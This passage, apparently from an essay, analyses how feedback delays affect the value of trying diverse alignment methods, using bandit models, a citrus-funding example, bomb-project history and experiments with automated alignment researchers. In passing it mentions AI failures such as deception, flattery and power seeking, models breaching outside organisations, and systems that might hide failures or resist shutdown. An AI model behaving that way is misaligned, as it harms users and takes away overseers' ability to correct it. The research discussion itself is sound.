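Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often choose a less reliable method with new weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing methods. Suppose methods A and B fail in the same 20 percent of cases, and method C fails in 40 percent of cases, independently of A. A and B will both fail in 20 percent of cases, while A and C will both fail in 8 percent.

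The analysis is a rough guide, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They count a condition as a weakness of a method if there is a non-negligible chance that the method fails under it, so two methods with the same weakness might still fail in different cases. The table also gives every condition equal weight, although some are surely more likely than others.

Some of the judgements can already be tested. In 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system, but Kenton and colleagues have since used debate to train one. Their experiment also showed that two methods can share a weakness without being equally vulnerable. Both kinds of training relied on a weaker judge, but debate protected the judge for much longer.

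### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. AI agents could remove that shortage. The most detailed test so far appeared in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of agents ten known failures to fix, including flattering users, deceiving them, giving in to harmful requests and seeking power.

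Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model on one processor for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, and it combined these fractions with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another would score 40 percent, and a method that made no progress on one test would score zero. The agents shared their results and code on a forum and a leaderboard.

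Chen and colleagues took several precautions against misleading scores. The agents never saw the test questions, and a hidden extra test checked whether the improvement carried over. The program rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Another AI system read each method's code to make sure it didn't use test data or copy a stronger model.

The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly did better in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

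Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had each published work on one of the failures, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues say, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts for each failure, so it is partly due to luck.

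The check on general abilities was also quite weak. For all ten failures, the winning models got worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but they passed because the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents produced 1,601 methods across all the experiments, but 98 percent of those for flattery used one basic approach, and 95 percent of those for power seeking used another. Each approach was the one that dominated the published literature on its problem. The lack of diversity didn't seem to hurt the agents' scores. Teams that began from human ideas did about as well as teams that chose their own direction, and giving the five agents five different human ideas made no difference. In the April experiment, by contrast, agents that started from different suggestions did much better than agents that all started the same way, which quickly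 settled on similar ideas.

We can't learn much from these results about diversity when feedback is delayed, because the agents got an answer within about an hour. They could leave an inferior method almost as soon as a better one appeared, and for two failures they did switch to a different kind of training. A field that waited years for its answers could not correct itself that quickly.

A smaller experiment suggests that scores on present tests may not predict which method will hold up best. Chen and colleagues ran two more teams that could use only methods another AI system rated as sufficiently new. These teams matched or beat the ordinary teams on the tests they optimised for. In the open-ended conversations, the new method aimed at power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the new method aimed at flattery did worse.

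### More experiments and the same wait

Automated research gives faster results on present models but does not directly bring forward tests on future ones, so the lag for those tests stays the same in years and grows in rounds. If researchers try n methods a year and the intended system is L years away, n × L results will be outstanding when it arrives.

If the system is four years away, a team that tries one method a week will have about 208 methods awaiting their final test when it arrives. A team of five agents that kept up the August pace, about 150 methods in two days, would try about 27,000 a year and have about 110,000 waiting. All of these methods would already have scores on present models.

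In the single-learner model, the payoff lost through a lag grows with the number of outstanding results. That loss matters less for alignment methods, because a bad method tried on a small research model harms nobody. The method that developers finally choose matters more, and the extra 109,800 methods improve that choice only as far as present scores predict future ones. Researchers can't estimate how accurate those predictions are until some methods have both scores.

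The extra trials can also make researchers overconfident. If 150 methods are equally good and luck moves each score by about three points, the best will look about 8 points better than it is, and with 110,000 methods, about 13 points better. A hidden test like the one in the August experiment corrects this error with little extra work, but it can't account for the difference between a small model today and the system the method is for. If nearly all the methods are variants of one approach, as they were for flattery, a single weakness could make them all fail.

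Automation could shorten the lag if it also speeds up work on AI capabilities, since the intended systems would then arrive sooner. But if agents tried methods fifty times as fast and halved the wait, there would still be twenty-five times as many outstanding results. Chen and colleagues also expect that harder alignment failures may appear only when a system works by itself for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

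Researchers can get results sooner by using each generation of models to test methods on the next. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to align. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65 percent is probably slightly too high, because Sonnet 5 chose its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the score.

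If developers repeated this with every new model, a method would get a partial result within one generation. Each step would be small, since the two models score 156 and 158 on the capability index that Chen and colleagues use. Even repeated successes would still be early signals, showing how far methods carry over between neighbouring models. Debate would get the test it has lacked since 2018 only when the debaters know things that nobody can check.

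## When a lag makes early diversity worth more, and when less

In some of these cases a lag gave people a reason to try more methods early, and in others a reason to try fewer.

| Case | Who decides | What they maximise | What the lag did to exploration | Did results come in time to switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single learner | One person | Total payoff over all rounds | Gave a reason to spread the first trials over every method | Yes over 10,000 rounds with a lag of 200, hardly over 40 rounds with a lag of 20 |
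| Medical trial | A planner or a drug firm | Patients' health or profit under patent | Fewer patients tried the new treatment, and firms avoided slow trials | Only for patients treated after the first outcomes |
| Research race | One agency or rival investors | The prize minus the costs | Less research in total, and rivals did too much of it early | Yes, because the race has no deadline |
| Network of scientists | Each scientist | Their own next result | Kept the first mix of methods in use for longer | Yes, because the model has no deadline |
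| Bomb project | One government | The earliest possible bomb | Planners paid for three production routes at once | Yes for the plutonium gun, no for the factories |
| Alignment | Many researchers and several companies | Nothing they all agree on | Nobody has measured it | Not yet for debate or weak-to-strong generalisation |

The network row rests on adding a lag to Zollman's model by calculation, so it has less support than the rows above it.

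The effect of a lag seems to depend on how many chances remain to use a result, and on whether the trials matter in themselves or only the method chosen at the end. The number of decision-makers does not explain the pattern, because the single learner and the hospital with 100 patients each decided alone, and a lag pushed them in opposite directions. The learner still had thousands of rounds to use the results, while the hospital was running out of patients. The bomb's planners were also short of time, but they paid for more methods because they needed only one to work and could abandon the rest.

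### A choice that falls in year ten

A hypothetical example, not a published result, shows how the number of remaining chances matters. Suppose the growers will replant all their groves in year ten, and the citrus funder has to tell them by then which method to use. Each method takes two years to develop and has a 30 percent chance of working. The funder develops one method, waits for its result, and starts another if it fails.

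Without a lag, each round of development and testing takes two years, so five rounds fit before the choice. A three-year lag lengthens each round to five years, so only two fit, and an eight-year lag leaves time for only one. With any longer lag, the funder has to choose before any results arrive.

With n rounds, the chance of finding a method that works is 1 − 0.7ⁿ if each round tests one method and 1 − 0.7²ⁿ if each tests two. The last two columns show the gain, in percentage points, from adding a second method to every round and from adding one only to the first round.

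| Lag | Rounds | One method per round | Two per round | Gain, two in every round | Gain, two in the first round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 83% | 97% | 14 | 5 |
| 3 years | 2 | 51% | 76% | 25 | 15 |
| 8 years | 1 | 30% | 51% | 21 | 21 |
| Over 8 years | 0 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

One extra method at the start becomes more valuable as the lag grows, because the funder has fewer later rounds to recover from a bad first choice. Once the lag passes eight years, the extra method's value drops to zero, because the funder has no way to tell which of the two methods is better.

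A second method in every round is a bigger commitment, and its value rises and then falls. Write x for the chance that every method in the funder's first line of research fails. A second line, equally good and independent of the first, helps only when the first fails and the second does not, so it adds

x × (1 − x)

The gain is largest, at 25 points, when x, the chance that the first line fails, is one half. A longer lag leaves fewer rounds and so raises x, in this example from 0.17 to 0.49 to 0.7. Lengthening the lag therefore increases the gain until x reaches one half and reduces it after that.

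The difficulty of the problem determines whether one line's chance of success is above or below one half when there is no lag. If each method had a 60 percent chance of working, the line would start above one half, and the gains from adding a second line would rise from 1 to 13 to 24 percentage points for lags of 0, 3 and 8 years. If each method had a 10 percent chance, the line would start below one half, and the gains would fall from 24 to 15 to 9 points. Each extra method would still be worth more with a longer lag, but the second line would contain only one method with an eight-year lag, compared with five with no lag.

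The funder could start a new method every two years without waiting for results. With a three-year lag, this would give three results by year ten, and a second line would then add 23 points instead of 25. The funder could also develop a spare method during the wait and adopt it untested if everything else failed. That would reduce the gains from a second line to 17 points for the three-year lag and 15 for the eight-year lag. Neither change affects the drop to zero.

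With a lag, the funder also has to develop more methods for the same chance of success. For an 83 percent chance, it develops 2.8 methods on average without a lag, 3.5 with a three-year lag and all five with an eight-year lag.

If money is limited, a funder may respond to a lag by developing more methods at the start but fewer in total. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans when each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. A planner with only one year to run trials should run 108, for a 66 percent chance of success. A planner with four years should run 66 a year until one succeeds, up to 264, for a 93 percent chance. Having one year instead of four therefore makes the first batch about 60 percent larger and the maximum number of trials less than half as large.

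### Choosing one method or using several

The zero in the last row of the deadline table depends on the growers using only one method. If they could use two in the same grove, and one working method was enough to save the trees, a funder with no results would have a 51 percent chance of success instead of 30 percent.

*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* gives three reasons to keep several approaches going: better information for a decision, keeping options open, and protection against a bad outcome. When no result can arrive before the choice and the choice is final, only the protection remains, and it requires using more than one approach. Dung and Mai take this view of AI safety, comparing safety methods to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

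Scherer has a similar case in which each project is a dart thrown at a board with 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few very large, and the planner keeps every payoff the darts hit. With darts costing $6,000 each and an average payoff of $7,032, the best result over 40 simulated boards came from throwing 50 at once. A planner with perfect aim would have thrown 22. The planner pays for many projects without learning anything between throws because each additional success is still worth having. The exact figure of 50 means little, since the results depended heavily on a few huge payoffs.

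### Shared flaws and split budgets

The gains in the deadline table depend on the methods failing independently. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that one flaw makes all of them fail, and that otherwise each works 30 percent of the time, as before. Every gain then halves, to about 7, 12 and 10 percentage points.

If methods of the original kind may share a flaw, the funder should look for a different kind of method for the second line. Each method of the original kind now has only a 15 percent chance of working. An alternative without the flaw would be a better second line if each of its methods had more than a 12 percent chance with a lag of eight years, 9 percent with a lag of three, or 3 percent with no lag. When the lag is short enough for many rounds, the first line will probably succeed unless the flaw is there, so more methods of the same kind add little. Independence matters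 less with a long lag, because the first line may also fail through bad luck.

A funder can also learn from early failures that a family of methods may be flawed, and move to another family if the results arrive in time. One failure raises the chance that the flaw exists from 50 to 59 percent, and five failures raise it to 86 percent. If the lag leaves no time to test five methods of one family in turn, a funder who pays for all five at once gets this evidence only after spending the money.

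The deadline table also assumes that a second method costs the first one nothing. If the funder has to split a fixed budget, two half-funded methods beat one fully funded method only if

1 − (1 − h)² > 0.3

where h is the chance that a half-funded method works. This requires h to be above about 16 percent, and the threshold is the same for any number of rounds. Half of 30 percent is 15, so if the chance of success were exactly proportional to money, the funder would do slightly better to concentrate it. If the second half of a budget buys less than the first, as it often does, diversity can pay. With h at 22 percent, the gains for the three lags would be 8, 12 and 9 points. Where a project needs an expensive laboratory before it can start, h may be close to zero.

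If the funder has to choose a method without seeing any results, splitting the budget can help only if the growers can use both methods. Otherwise, the funder ends up recommending a method that got half the money, which is worse than recommending one that got all of it.

### Rough results now or good results later

An early signal can make diversity worthwhile even when the final results come too late to guide the choice. Suppose a quick test right after development gives the correct verdict on a method 80 percent of the time, whether or not the method works. The funder develops two methods and picks the one that tests better, or either one if they test the same. This raises the chance of picking one that works from 30 to 43 percent.

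For a quick test that is right with probability a, the gain from the second method is

0.42 × (a − 0.5)

where 0.42 is the chance that exactly one of the two works, the only case in which the choice matters. A test that is right half the time adds nothing, and a perfect one adds the full 21 points. A test that is right less than half the time does harm. Nelson made the same condition central for military development, where parallel work may be a very good strategy if early stages can remove much of the uncertainty.

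Having more methods to choose from does not make up for an inaccurate test. If the funder uses the quick test to choose among five methods, the chance of picking one that works is 58 percent. With ten methods it is 63 percent, and it is still 63 percent with 100,000. Of every 100 methods, 24 work and pass the test and 14 pass without working, so a method that passes has a 24 in 38 chance of working, or 63 percent, however many others there are. Improving the test from 80 to 90 percent accuracy would raise that limit to 79 percent.

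*Optimal sequential treatment allocation* (2017) studies the same choice for doctors, who can measure a patient's outcome early and imprecisely, or wait for a better measurement while new patients arrive. For the citrus funder with two methods per round, the quick test gives a 63 percent chance. Waiting for the real result gives 76 percent with a three-year lag and 51 percent with an eight-year lag. So the funder should wait if the lag is three years and rely on the quick test if it is eight, though using both would be better than either alone.

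Planning to react to results can also backfire. In a staged medical trial, doctors check early results and may then stop enrolling patients. Checking twice gives them two chances to be misled by luck, so a staged trial needs a larger maximum size than an ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary trial needs 100 patients. A staged trial checks after 55, stops there half the time, and otherwise continues to 110, for an average of 82.5. If 50 more patients join while the doctors wait for the first 55 outcomes, the average rises to 107.5, which is more than the ordinary trial needs. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (2023) calculates how much of the saving from staged trials is lost to delay, and the loss can exceed the saving.

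### Where alignment falls

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) contains the nearest published model. It extends the bandit problem to an AI agent that does not know its environment or what a person wants, and that incurs a penalty for asking the person. The model does not include researchers choosing between alignment methods, so what follows is an inference from the deadline example.

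The value of early diversity depends most on whether scores on present models are an early signal of how a method will do on much stronger systems, and on whether developers could replace a method after it failed on the first strong system. To replace it, they would have to notice the failure, survive it, and have another method ready. The table shows how many points a second method adds in each case, if each method works 30 percent of the time and failures are independent.

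| | Nobody can switch after a failure | Developers can switch after half of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No early signal | 0 | 10.5 |
| Early signal that is right 80 percent of the time | 13 | 17 |

In the top left cell, money spread over rival methods is wasted unless developers can use several of them together. It is better spent on the most promising method or on finding an early signal. In the top right, the late result comes from the first strong system, and a second method is worth having only because developers can put it in place afterwards. The plutonium bomb project was close to the bottom right. A pilot reactor revealed the problem, and a small group was already working on implosion.

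It is unclear whether alignment currently has useful early signals. Automated researchers produce scores quickly, but the scores come from small models and familiar failures. We would need to know whether methods that score better on one generation of models also do better on a much stronger one. If the ranking carried over, alignment would move to the bottom row, and extra methods would be valuable up to a limit set by the signal's accuracy. If the ranking were no better than chance, 100,000 methods would be worth no more than one.

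The evidence from current systems about switching is fairly encouraging. When Anthropic's models breached outside organisations in 2026, the company found out and added new tests. But the same may not hold for systems that hide their failures or resist correction. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change. For example, if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, developers would benefit from already having a training method that makes it less likely. Such methods take time to develop and would have to be ready before developers depended on systems that resist. In the citrus example, a spare that takes two years to develop would not help growers whose trees will die this winter.

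Being able to switch also creates a risk of switching too soon. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) studies a learner with a safe default who explores when the default seems to be doing badly. When feedback is late, the learner can wrongly conclude that the default is inferior and explore aggressively before enough results are in. The proposed rule requires stronger evidence when delays are longer. Its simulations use 100 arms and 50,000 rounds, far more than the makers of the first strong AI system would have. But they might also be tempted to abandon their default too soon after one alarming early result.

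Combining methods can move alignment out of the top left cell only if the methods are compatible. Dung and Mai judge that human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit the way companies now train models, so developers could combine them fairly easily, although the first three would tend to fail together. Debate assumes that a system learns its abilities and its alignment together, and nobody has shown how well it fits with ordinary training. If it does fit, a developer could combine it with representation engineering, which shares few of its weaknesses, and gain protection even without an early signal. Dung and Mai think the leading AI companies are well placed to test the fit, since they already have the infrastructure.

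### One programme or several laboratories

Suppose two companies build strong AI systems at about the same time, each safety method has a 30 percent chance of working, and a failure at either company would be a catastrophe for everyone. If both use the same method, there is a 30 percent chance that both systems are safe. If they use different, independent methods, both methods have to work, so the chance falls to 9 percent. Diversity in what companies deploy is then harmful, though diversity in what they study may still be useful. If a failure stayed within one company and the others could learn from it, the second method would be a backup, and the chance that at least one worked would be 51 percent. Whether diversity in deployment helps therefore depends on how far the damage from one failed system would spread.

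The race and the bomb project had no equivalent of this problem. One success was enough, and a failed method mostly cost money.

Competition also limits which methods companies try. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid Scientist AI and iterated amplification for fear of falling behind their rivals, and suggest that a publicly funded programme could pursue them instead. Similarly, firms avoid slow cancer trials, and public funders sometimes pay for them. A single programme could also hold some methods in reserve, which a company has less reason to do if its rivals would benefit equally.

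But one programme might fund many versions of a single broad approach and lose the independence that makes a second line of research useful. Several laboratories with different beliefs might protect that independence better, as Zollman's scientists do, if they do not simply copy the cheapest method. Outsiders could check now whether the companies' methods differ, if the companies disclosed enough about how they train their models.

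The number of laboratories also affects how much time anyone has to switch. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can agree to hold back their capabilities so that safety work keeps up. If the danger from running ahead is low, the agreement fails. If the danger is high, the agreement can last no matter how long each firm keeps its newest models private. If the danger is moderate, the agreement can last only if firms release their models soon enough for rivals to notice cheating. In that case, earlier release would give every laboratory more rounds to test methods. In the deadline example, extra rounds matter most when only one or two would otherwise fit. A firm that thinks the danger is low has no such reason to wait, whatever the state of its alignment methods.
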